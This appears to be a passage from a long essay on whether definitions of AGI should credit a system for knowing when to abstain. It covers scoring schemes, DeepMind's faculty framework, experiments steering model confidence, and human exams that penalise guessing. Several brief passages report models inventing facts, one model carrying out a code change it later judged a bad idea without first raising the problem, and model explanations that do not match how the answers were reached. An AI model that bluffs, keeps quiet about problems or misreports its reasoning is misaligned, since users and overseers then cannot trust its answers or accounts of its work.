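The item's four points matter when people set the threshold below 100. Khoja forecasts a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. When the magazine AI Frontiers cross-posted Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja added that newer models had increased his confidence in the forecast. A system with full marks on everything except retrieval precision would score 96, so it could pass the 95 threshold while freely making up facts.

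### Fourati's objection to averaging

Fourati objects that adding up points lets strengths in some domains make up for failures in others. A system can excel at mathematics, be unable to remember anything new, and still get a respectable total. Fourati argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole.

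The proposed remedy is the generalised mean. For *n* domains with scores *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>*n*</sub>, it is

*M*<sub>*p*</sub> = [(*s*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / *n*]<sup>1/*p*</sup>

The exponent *p* sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the *n* scores multiplied together. At *p* = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is lower still when the scores are uneven. For two domains with scores of 100 and 25, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40.

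Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%. In Fourati's calculation, GPT-5's ordinary average is 58%, one point above the published total. Its geometric mean is 16% and its harmonic mean is close to zero.

Most of the fall comes from GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces that score with one millionth of full marks. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 39% instead of 16%.

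The stricter average gives abstention hardly any extra weight. With full marks for precision, GPT-5's retrieval score would double from 40% to 80%. Doubling one of ten scores multiplies their geometric mean by 2<sup>1/10</sup>, or about 1.07, so GPT-5's would rise from 16% to 17%. Its ordinary total would also rise by about 7%, from 57 to 61. By contrast, raising the storage score from 0 to 30%, as Fourati simulates, would lift the geometric mean to about 55%.

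Using a stricter average within the retrieval domain has a much bigger effect. GPT-5 scores 67% for fluency and 0% for precision, so the ordinary average, weighted 60 to 40, is 40%. The weighted geometric mean, which Fourati calculates in an appendix, is 0.3%. The 24% result does not use this figure, which is one reason Fourati calls 24% an upper bound.

The table shows what each method does to a system that has full marks everywhere except for a zero in retrieval precision:

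| Average within retrieval | Average across domains | Value used for zero | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | 0 | 96% |
| Arithmetic | Geometric | not needed | 95% |
| Geometric | Geometric | 1% | 83% |
| Geometric | Geometric | one millionth | 58% |
| Geometric | Geometric | 0 | 0% |

In the second row the system keeps its 6 points for fluency, so its retrieval score is 60% and no domain scores zero. In the last three rows the result depends entirely on the number that replaces the zero, and nothing about the system determines that number.

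Fourati offers some outside evidence for the measure: GPT-5's score of 24% is closer than 58% to its results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which were about 18% for the Pro version and 10% for another setting. But this doesn't show that the measure captures abstention, because GPT-5.5, which reportedly tends to be confidently wrong, later scored 85% on the same puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of the objection. They warn that a total can be misleading, since a system with 90 points and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend also reporting the score for each domain. But domain scores can still hide a failure to avoid false recall. A system that makes up facts but has perfect fluency would score 6 out of 10 for retrieval, which looks like moderate ability rather than complete failure on one item, so readers would also need the score for that item.

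### Is it a memory ability?

One can reasonably treat false recall as a memory problem. With search switched off, SimpleQA tests whether a system can recall facts, and a made-up fact is a failure of recall. But avoiding hallucinations has a weaker link to CHC theory than the rest of the domain does. The appendix matches each of the six kinds of fluency to a narrow ability in the theory but lists none for avoiding hallucinations. The item was probably included more because chatbots are known to hallucinate than because of research on human intelligence.

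People also decline to answer when they cannot finish a proof or when a task does not make sense, but the definition mostly leaves this out. In algebra, for example, a system can earn full marks by scoring above 90% on the MATH benchmark, whether its remaining answers are blank or confidently wrong. A system that admits ignorance about film dates can therefore earn all 4 points for retrieval precision even if it bluffs in algebra, while a system that does the reverse earns none of them.

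If both kinds of restraint depend on the same ability, a memory test is a fair sample of it. But Wen and colleagues surveyed studies that disagreed about whether abstention carries over between domains. If it does not, the 4 points measure one narrow skill, and the definition needs similar tests in other domains. Google DeepMind's framework avoids this difficulty by making metacognition a separate faculty.

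An anecdote in a LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi* (2025), describes a failure that a memory test would miss. The writer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to restructure some code, and the model did exactly that and left the code more confusing. When the writer then asked whether the change had been a good idea, the model said it was not. The model could judge the request when asked but did not raise the problem before it started work, even though it had not forgotten or invented anything.

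The same post criticises the rule on tools for allowing one aid but not another. Hendrycks and colleagues switch off search because it can cover up an unreliable memory, but they let GPT-5 reason in writing before it answers. Banning search makes sense in a test of memory, but it removes useful evidence from a test of self-knowledge. A system that realises it is unsure can look the answer up, and deciding when to do so takes much the same judgement as deciding when to decline.

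### How much weight should it have?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that their weights are only one of many reasonable choices. Psychometrics can derive weights from data. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. A test therefore gets more weight if its scores correlate closely with scores on all the others. Krakauer applied this method to the scores of 19 language models on five benchmarks. A single factor explained 90% of the variation, compared with 40–60% in typical human tests, and all five benchmarks contributed almost equally to it.

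Krakauer's data give only the percentage of right answers, so they cannot show where abstention belongs. Researchers could add a measure of abstention and rerun the analysis. If it correlated strongly with the other abilities, a separate item would add little information. If it correlated weakly, the item would add information but get a low weight in the general factor. Either way, the result would show how abstention relates to other abilities, but not how much it matters.

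The benefit of skipping questions depends on *L*, the penalty for a wrong answer. If the system skips the 20 questions out of 100 that it is least likely to get right, it gives up 2 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones on average, so its score changes by 18*L* − 2 points. The gain is 4 points when *L* is 1/3. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25%, which is a low threshold for someone who wants to know the safe dose of a drug.

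## Google DeepMind's frameworks: self-knowledge as a faculty

Researchers at Google DeepMind have given self-knowledge a larger role than a few points in a total score. In 2023 they called it a prerequisite for generality, and in 2026 they made it one of ten faculties in which a system has to match people.

### Levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a set of "Levels of AGI" based on six principles drawn from nine earlier definitions. One principle limits AGI to cognitive and metacognitive tasks, excluding physical ones. It treats metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help, as prerequisites for generality. An agent uses the second ability when it cannot find a signed contract and asks the user where it is. OpenAI's charter takes nearly the opposite view by emphasizing autonomy,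 which Morris and colleagues rate separately.

The levels run from "emerging" (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better) to "superhuman" (better than everyone). A "competent" AGI must do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at the emerging level and left the competent level empty. Three years later, Huang and Brockman said that AGI had arrived, so the table is now a record of how systems were rated in 2023.

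The word "most" leaves it unclear whether a system must know when to ask for help. If one task in fifty tests this ability, a system that never asks can fail that task and still qualify as competent, even though the ability is a prerequisite under the principle. The table lists learning new skills as an example of a metacognitive task, but not asking for help.

### Ten faculties and a profile

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, presents a more detailed scheme than the levels, which three of its authors had also worked on. It divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the rest.

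Testers would first give a system private tests of each faculty. They would then give the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what share of those adults the system outperforms.

The profile has no total score, so strength in mathematics cannot make up for weak metacognition. Burnell and colleagues say a system that lags behind people in even one faculty does not match the generality of human intelligence. The profile meets Fourati's objection to averaging without requiring anyone to choose a number to replace a zero.

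A tester could still average scores within a faculty. Burnell and colleagues leave the scoring method open, and the simplest one they mention is to combine the results of all the tests for that faculty. Their entry for metacognition lists ten abilities. Suppose a tester weights them equally, and a system scores 70 out of 100 on nine of them and zero on estimating its chance of being right. Its average is 63. If the median adult scores 60, the profile will show above-median metacognition for a system that cannot tell when it is likely to be wrong.

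Comparing systems with people also makes the standard relative. If most adults judge their own reliability badly, a system can do better than the median adult and still judge its own badly. The 5% limit on false recall in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition does not depend on how well people do.

The framework applies to whole systems, including any built-in tools. If a developer adds a separate filter that blocks questions the model would get wrong, the filter counts toward the system's metacognition. In Chollet's scheme, it would count as a prior and earn little credit. Burnell and colleagues admit that this aspect of their framework is odd, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The software around a model can have a large effect on its score. According to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard testing software and 99.9% with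 an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

### What the metacognition entry lists

| Part | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knowing one's limitations, one's ways of learning, what one has in memory, and one's habits of behaviour |
| Monitoring | Confidence calibration, judging one's progress in learning, noticing errors, judging where a piece of information came from |
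| Control | Correcting errors, choosing how to learn |

Several of these abilities would help a system decide when not to answer. A system that knows its limitations could expect to do badly on obscure film dates. If it knows what it has in memory, it could tell that it has nothing on *Starlight Reverie*. Judging where information came from could help it separate a fact it read from one it made up. Burnell and colleagues remark that this self-knowledge might be a special case of knowledge about the world. For example, a system that has read its own test results knows its weaknesses the same way it knows another system's.

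Confidence calibration is the closest match to the estimate in Chow's rule. Burnell and colleagues define it as accurately estimating the likelihood that an action will succeed or a response will be correct. Because the definition covers actions, it applies to agents as well as to question-answering. It also requires more than statistical calibration. The system from the first section that always states 0.62 is calibrated but does not accurately estimate the chance that any particular response is correct, so a good test would have to give it a lower score.

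The list of metacognitive abilities does not include declining to answer, or asking for help, the example from 2023. Metacognitive control means using self-knowledge to adjust one's thinking, but its two entries concern fixing mistakes and deciding what to study. The closest ability to declining is inhibitory control, which is listed under another faculty, executive functions. It is the ability to change, withhold or suppress a habitual response in favour of one that suits the goal. A chatbot that usually answers whatever it is asked would need inhibitory control to say "I don't know".

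A tester could therefore cover the whole metacognition entry without offering a chance to abstain. If the 100-question system stated its true chances of being right (0.9, 0.5 and 0.1) and then answered every question, it would get full marks for confidence calibration. Its failure to withhold the 20 answers with a 0.1 chance of being right would show up only in a test of inhibitory control, and only if that test included questions of this kind.

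### Is the threshold an ability?

Burnell and colleagues separate what a system can do from its propensities, meaning what it tends to do. Their examples include how willing a system is to take risks and how well it aligns with human values. They consider propensities important for safety and reliability but leave them out of the ten faculties.

This separation raises an objection to giving credit for abstention. Estimating the chance of being right is an ability, but choosing how high that chance must be before answering looks like a disposition, or a value. Suppose two systems have the same knowledge and the same accurate estimates. The bold one answers whenever its chance is above 0.4, so it attempts 80 of the 100 questions. The cautious one requires 0.8 and attempts 50. With a penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer, the bold system scores 53.3 and the cautious one 43.3. With a penalty of 3,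 the bold system scores 0 and the cautious one 30. Which threshold is better depends on the penalty, and the right penalty depends on who is harmed by an error and how much they mind. People with equal knowledge also differ in how readily they guess. A definition that gave points for abstaining would therefore treat one attitude to risk as a form of intelligence.

The objection is much weaker for questions that have no answer. Even a system that guesses readily has nothing to gain by naming the author of a novel once it has detected that the novel does not exist. If it names one anyway, it has probably failed to detect this.

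For ordinary questions, a good reply is that adjusting the threshold to stated stakes is itself an ability. Suppose an examiner announces a penalty of 1/3 for one exam and 3 for another. From the penalties and its own estimates, a system can calculate that it should attempt 80 questions in the first exam and 50 in the second, for a combined score of 83.3. The bold system scores 53.3 across the two exams and the cautious one 73.3. Their lower scores can't be put down to a difference in taste, because the examiner stated the penalties. To measure ability, a tester should therefore look at how a system's answering changes with the stakes, not at how often it declines. This fits the framework, because inhibitory control means choosing the response that suits the goal, and a stated penalty supplies the goal.

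A system might understand the penalty and score badly because it doesn't care about points, but this can happen on any test, as when a student makes no effort at algebra. Cases outside exams are harder because users rarely state a penalty. The system has to work out that a wrong drug dose is worse than a wrong film date, which takes knowledge of the world and of people, and that is still ability. But two doctors could agree on every fact and still disagree about how many patients should go without advice to prevent one wrong dose, so part of the threshold for answering depends on values, however capable the system is.

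### Do models act on their confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and Princeton, tested monitoring and control together. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010, and gave each one four possible answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, all old models by late 2026. They dropped a fifth model, Llama 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

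In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence from the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often the model was right on a separate set of 1,000 questions. They also asked each model to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In the second phase, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained 56.6% of the time. A rise of 0.1 in its first-phase confidence predicted a drop of about 12 percentage points in its chance of abstaining. Confidence had roughly ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, the availability of relevant outside information, or the question's wording and topic. This is evidence against the view that models only learn which kinds of question call for "I don't know", at least for questions of this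 type. However, much of the variation in abstaining remained unexplained.

Using confidence to abstain is also different from abstaining well. The table turns GPT-4o's results into scores:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, *L* = 1 | Score, *L* = 2 | Score, *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No option to abstain | 637 | 363 | 0 | 274 | −89 | −452 |
| Option to abstain | 300 | 134 | 566 | 166 | 32 | −102 |

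GPT-4o avoided 229 wrong answers by abstaining but gave up 337 right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. It would have scored higher by answering everything if the penalty for each wrong answer were 1, or by answering nothing if the penalty were 3. Its choices beat both of those policies only for penalties between about 1.5 and 2.2.

GPT-4o could have made better use of its confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues report that a randomly chosen right answer from GPT-4o had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. If that held for these 1,000 questions, at least 80% of its 434 most confident answers would have been right. The prompt may be part of the reason it didn't do better. It included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though all of them had one, and that it was "better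 to be safe than sorry". It did not mention a penalty, so GPT-4o could not work out the right confidence threshold for answering. The model was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%.

In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's internal activity. They first recorded this activity on 25 questions Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and took the difference between the two averages. Then they added or subtracted this difference while Gemma processed 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without the intervention, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence.

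Gemma's knowledge presumably stayed the same. When pushed toward high confidence, it answered about 60 more of every 100 questions than when pushed toward low confidence, and it got about half of the additional answers right. A test that simply rewarded abstention would have rated Gemma as far better at knowing its limits when it was pushed toward low confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. These shares deserve some caution because the measure of the shift in confidence includes the probability Gemma gave to the abstain option, which is very close to the outcome they wanted to explain. The intervention does show that something inside the model, closely related to confidence, causes it to answer or abstain. It is weaker evidence that confidence and the decision rule are separate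 stages.

The fourth phase comes nearest to testing the reply about stated stakes. The models had to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. All four abstained more as the threshold rose, and their confidence from the first phase still helped to predict which questions they would decline. But most did not apply the threshold as stated. A model that followed the instruction exactly and was 80% confident would switch from answering to abstaining at a threshold of 80%. For GPT-4o, the switch came at about 46%. Its fitted rule was roughly

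switching threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6

so at 60% confidence it switched at about 10%, and even at 100% confidence it switched at about 82%. The factor of 1.8 would be 1 in a model that gave equal weight to a point of confidence and a point of threshold. It was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. Some of the departure may come from the measurement, since the models had to consult their own sense of confidence and Kumaran and colleagues used a rescaled probability in its place.

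These two numbers help separate ability from disposition. A model that adds the same margin of safety at every threshold may just be cautious, but one that responds too much or too little as the threshold changes is not using the information correctly. GPT-4o showed both patterns. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to weigh errors against unnecessary abstentions differently. Consistent with this, the four models' abstention rates in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82%, although confidence predicted abstention in all of them.

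The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. With the wording that worked for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues had another model write 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. They used the paraphrase that made Gemma abstain on every question at that threshold. Testing only the original wording would have suggested that Gemma could not follow a threshold.

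The models' verbal ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models. So when a model declines to answer, it seems to draw on a kind of self-assessment that its answer probabilities don't fully capture.

### The Kaggle contest

The framework came without a set of tests, and Burnell and colleagues named metacognition as one of the areas with large gaps in testing. To fill these gaps, Google DeepMind announced a contest along with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* in March 2026. The contest invited people to build tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, in five tracks: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes totaled $200,000. The top two entries in each track would receive $10,000 each, and the four best overall would receive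 $25,000 each.

One of the contest's four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark from Eros GenAI that measures whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article is an opinion piece, mostly about trust in AI tools for building software, and it opens with Hacker News commenters' accusations that a different winner was AI-generated. It gives no scores from GAUGE, so the prize is better evidence of interest in the subject than of what models can do.

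In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon, an entrant in the metacognition track, describes the difficulty of designing such a test. Because a model might state well-calibrated confidence levels and never act on them, zxsimon wanted to avoid asking for them and used a betting game instead. The model answers or abstains and stakes money on its choice, so its decisions reveal its confidence. But zxsimon notes that this works only if the model is rational, risk-neutral and trying to maximize its expected winnings.

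The objection about propensities is also a problem of measurement. Suppose a right answer wins $1 and a wrong one loses $1. A risk-neutral model answers when it estimates its chance of being right at above 0.5, so a tester who assumes risk neutrality will infer from a refusal that the estimate is lower. But a model that weights losses twice as heavily as gains will decline whenever its estimate is below two-thirds. If it declines at 0.6, the tester will conclude that it underrates its own knowledge, even though its estimate is accurate. One remedy is to offer the same bet with known odds, such as drawing a red ball from a bag of 60 red and 40 white. If the model declines that bet too, its caution explains the choice.

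Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry in the executive-functions track by zxsimon and a partner, gives an example of what the framework calls monitoring without control. The model noticed its error but failed to correct it. In one of the benchmark's games, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm. A Claude Haiku model put five days into a farm that could no longer be finished in time, and wrote that this had been a critical mistake. It then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. It would have got full marks on a test that measured only whether it recognised the mistake.

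Google DeepMind has since turned to reliability. Its Humanity's First Exam, launched in November 2026, checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Reliability differs from self-knowledge, since a system can be reliable on easy questions and still guess on hard ones instead of declining to answer.

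### Wisdom or intelligence?

Others have argued for metacognition without including it in a definition of intelligence. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues argue that AI has become smart faster than it has become wise. They define wisdom as a set of abilities for handling problems that calculation cannot solve because the goals conflict, nobody can assign probabilities, or the situation is unprecedented.

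On their account, people handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, which often conflict. People need metacognition to find the information that a method requires, choose between methods and reject an absurd result. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who recognises a gap in her knowledge of a patient's history, seeks out a junior colleague who knows more about it and defers to him. Johnson and colleagues call recognising such a gap intellectual humility, and they observe that language models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance.

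Johnson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of metacognition. One is checking one's memory or reasoning, which improves results on tasks with clear right answers. The other, which interests them most, is weighing several perspectives on a problem that may have no single right answer. Most tests of abstention fall outside this second kind. Declining a SimpleQA question, for example, is a matter of checking one's memory. Johnson and colleagues accept that tests of confidence are practical and can separate how much a system knows from how well it judges what it knows, but they consider them too narrow to capture the problems that call for wisdom.

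Johnson and colleagues also disagree with Google DeepMind about what a test should examine. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can accomplish and take no position on how it does so. Johnson and colleagues want to judge the reasoning as well as the result, because a system could copy a wise person's decisions without being wise. For example, a model might decline the right questions only because it has learned which phrasings call for declining. It would earn credit under the DeepMind framework until it failed a test with new phrasings, but it would earn none on a wisdom test if the tester could see its reasoning. That condition is hard to meet, since Johnson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that models' explanations often do not match how they reached their answers.

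The article mostly treats wisdom as separate from intelligence. It contrasts being wise with being smart, and lists solving tricky integrals among the abilities that people would not call wise. One passage describes moving beyond "a narrow view of intelligence as optimization" toward wisdom, which leaves room for a broader view of intelligence that includes wisdom, but the article neither endorses nor rejects that view. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both this article and Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI. The two are compatible, because a person can think metacognition is essential for a good machine and still give it little weight in a definition of an intelligent one.

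Placing abstention under wisdom would deal with the objection about thresholds. Johnson and colleagues point out that most theories of wisdom include concern for other people as well as skill. To decline to guess at a dose, a doctor needs the ability to tell that she is unsure, and she must also care what happens to the patient if she is wrong. A definition of wisdom can count both, but a definition of intelligence that did so would have to rate a callous doctor as less intelligent than an equally well-informed kind one.

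## Human exams that penalise guessing

Many multiple-choice exams deduct points for wrong answers but not for blanks, a practice that began long before anyone tested a language model. Results from these exams show how people behave when they can skip a question, and how much their choice to answer or skip depends on things other than knowledge.

### Formula scoring

The usual method is formula scoring. For questions with *k* choices,

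score = right answers − wrong answers/(*k* − 1)

Each wrong answer on a five-choice question loses the candidate a quarter of a point. A candidate who picks at random gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses 1/4 the rest of the time, so the average gain is 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0. Someone who knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 will get 8 of those right and 32 wrong on average, for an expected score of 60, compared with 68 without the deduction.

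In the terms of Chow's rule, the penalty is *L* = 1/(*k* − 1), so the confidence threshold is *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) = 1/*k*. For five choices that is 0.2, exactly the chance of a blind guess. A candidate's favourite option can't have a lower chance than that, because five probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be below 0.2. So a candidate who judges the options accurately never raises their expected score by leaving a blank. Anyone who can rule out even one option should guess, as the first column of results shows:

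| Options ruled out, of five | Chance of being right | Expected gain, *L* = 1/4 | Expected gain, *L* = 1/3 | Expected gain, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0 | −0.07 | −0.60 |
| One | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Two | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.33 |
| Three | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0 |

Formula scoring therefore removes the average gain from blind guessing without rewarding caution. An examiner who wants to reward caution has to set the penalty above 1/(*k* − 1). But when a question has no listed choices, a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right, so even a quarter-point penalty makes leaving a blank the better choice for a candidate with no idea.

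The standard argument for the deduction, as *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* explains, is that guessing makes scores less reliable by adding random error. But the deduction does not reduce this error for people who guess anyway. Over 40 blind guesses, the standard deviation of the score is about 3.2 points with the deduction and 2.5 without it. Scores become more reliable only if the deduction persuades people to leave blanks, and under formula scoring, only people who dislike risk have a reason to do so.

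### How the SAT dropped its deduction

The SAT, an American college entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer. Newspapers called this a guessing penalty, but the College Board, which runs the test, never did. Math with Bad Drawings' *The Lesson I Learned from Hating on the SAT's Guessing Policy* (2014) argues that the College Board was right, since the score depends on whether answers are right or wrong, not on how a student arrived at them.

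In March 2014 the College Board announced that it would end the SAT's deduction for wrong answers, along with the compulsory essay and obscure vocabulary, according to PBS's *College Board redesigns the SAT*. *College Board Unveils ‘Draft’ Materials for New SAT* (Adams, 2014) reported that the new test was due in spring 2016. The stated aim was to take some of the strategy out of test-taking (Education Week, 2014). The College Board may also have had a commercial motive. The Christian Science Monitor's *College Board changes SAT to look a lot more like ACT* noted that the redesign made the SAT more like the rival ACT, which had recently overtaken it in popularity.

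*A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, a 1981 ETS research report, had already used SAT verbal sections to examine whether scores with and without the deduction could share one scale. The redesigned SAT also has four choices per question instead of five, so a blind guess now earns a quarter of a point on average. A blank earns nothing, so students no longer have any reason to leave one, however little they know. They had little reason to under the old rule either, but a student who took the word "penalty" literally could lose points by skipping questions that were worth a guess.

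### What a blank measures

In *To Guess or Not to Guess*, Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) examined the usual assumptions about what test-takers know, how they respond and what they are trying to achieve. They endorsed counting only right answers, which discourages blanks and is less affected than a guessing penalty by differences in candidates' motives, their errors in judging their own uncertainty, and badly written questions.

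Two candidates who know the same material, and know exactly which questions they can't answer, may leave different numbers of blanks only because they need different scores. Suppose each knows the answers to 60 of 100 five-choice questions and has no idea about the other 40, and the exam uses formula scoring. If one needs 62 points to pass, she should guess at all 40, because that gives her about a 27% chance of passing and leaving them blank gives her none. If the other needs only 60, she should leave all 40 blank, because that guarantees a pass and guessing could make her fail.

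Attitude to risk has a similar effect. Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave 406 people in the Boston area practice questions from SAT history tests, penalising wrong answers in only some conditions. Everyone answered every question when there was no penalty, but women answered significantly fewer than men when there was one. Baldiga found no difference between the sexes in knowledge of history or in confidence, so the gap is hard to describe as a difference in self-knowledge. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of it. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions got lower scores.

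*Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests* found that, on Turkey's college admissions test, women in the quantitative track skipped more questions than men, especially in maths and on hard questions. The gap reversed in literature, so skipping isn't simply a fixed trait of women. Students' views of their own ability in a subject explained part of the pattern, which means some of the blanks reflect self-assessment, whether or not it was accurate. Removing the penalty doesn't always remove the blanks. Rosich, Suárez and colleagues studied an online entrance exam in Uruguay where women left more questions unanswered than men even though wrong answers carried no penalty.

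### Exams that changed the price of an error

Spain's entrance exam for medical specialties, known as the MIR, offers a cleaner comparison. A right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, so *L* = 1/3. In 2014 the questions had five choices, and a blind guess lost points on average. In 2015 the organisers cut the choices to four, which made a blind guess worth zero on average. Candidates answered nine more questions each on average, according to Women In Academia Report's *Research Examines How Men and Women Differ in Answering Multiple-Choice Test Questions* (2024). Four-choice questions are also easier, which may account for part of the rise. The fall in blanks is a poor reason to conclude that the 2015 candidates knew their limits less well than those of 2014.

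Women skipped more questions than men in the upper half of the ranking, but men skipped more in the bottom fifth. In the published version of the study, *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited*, Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues (2026) conclude that reducing the number of choices put men and women on equal terms among candidates who answer most of the questions.

By 2019, candidates hardly abstained. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020), in *Gender Gap and Multiple Choice Exams in Public Selection Processes*, analysed the results of 11,695 candidates. On average, candidates answered 130 of the 225 questions correctly and 85 incorrectly, and left 10 blank. Their coverage was therefore about 96% and their selective risk about 39%. That error rate would be alarming in a hospital, but answering almost every question is sensible in the exam, because a candidate who can rule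 out one choice gains by guessing. The schools that prepare candidates also strongly advise them not to skip questions.

Women left 10.25 questions blank on average and men 9.62. If women had answered as many questions as men, and had got the extra ones right at their usual rate, their average score would have risen by less than 1 point. The gap in scores was about 4 points, so the difference in blanks explains little of it. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues suggest that intensive preparation shrinks the difference in skipping that other studies have found, in which case abstention depends partly on coaching.

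Chile removed the penalty for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that the change reduced the gap between men and women in skipped questions. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among strong candidates.

Other evidence favours penalties. Perrone and Funk (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, gave more than 500 economics students in Spain a final exam with penalties on one part only, and randomly varied which questions carried them. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with penalties. Students' aversion to risk changed how they answered but not their overall scores. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal (2007), in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, found in simulations that the best penalty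 was fairly high. Penalties put risk-averse candidates at a disadvantage, but this distortion was small compared with the measurement error that the penalties prevented.

That conclusion is compatible with Budescu and Bar-Hillel's worry, because a penalty can improve the ranking of candidates by knowledge even if the blanks reflect a mixture of ignorance, caution and coaching.

Examiners can award marks for blanks instead of deducting them for errors, but the same mixture appears. Iriberri and Rey-Biel, in *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, used about 10,000 maths tests in which a wrong answer always scored 0. A blank scored 0 on half of the questions and +1 on the other half. Girls left more blanks than boys when blanks earned a point, and this lowered their scores. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues cite research showing that risk-averse people leave fewer blanks when blanks are rewarded than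 when errors carry an equivalent penalty.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

One way round the problem is to ask people how sure they are of each answer and check whether they were surer when they were right. A common measure, which Kumaran and colleagues reported for GPT-4o, is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for someone whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right, and 100% for someone who is always surer of right answers. Adding ten percentage points to every rating leaves it unchanged, so it measures how well people tell their right answers from their wrong ones, separately from how bold they are in general.

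This measure doesn't separate discrimination from knowledge so easily. The system in the earlier 100-question example, which knows its chances exactly, scores 85% on it. Suppose a stronger system has a 0.9 chance on 80 questions and a 0.5 chance on the other 20, and also knows its chances exactly. It gets 82 right instead of 62, but its score on the measure falls to 72% because the questions differ less in difficulty for it. A researcher who compared raw scores like these with intelligence could conclude that more intelligent people are worse at judging their own chances, even if everyone judged them perfectly.

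Psychologists therefore often use a ratio called meta-*d*′/*d*′. *d*′ measures how well a person distinguishes the right answer from the alternatives, and meta-*d*′ is the value of *d*′ at which an ideal judge would produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the person's confidence ratings reflect all the information behind their answers, and a ratio of 0.5 means that the ratings leave out much of it. The ratio works best with two-choice questions of similar difficulty, but most intelligence tests don't consist of such questions.

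A more direct approach is for the intelligence test to measure how confident people are in their answers. The statistician Leonard Savage recommended such exams in 1971, arguing that ordinary tests encourage people to speak as if they were certain when they are only fairly sure. *Scoring Rules and Decision Analysis Education* (Bickel, 2010) describes courses with exams where students give a probability for every option instead of choosing one.

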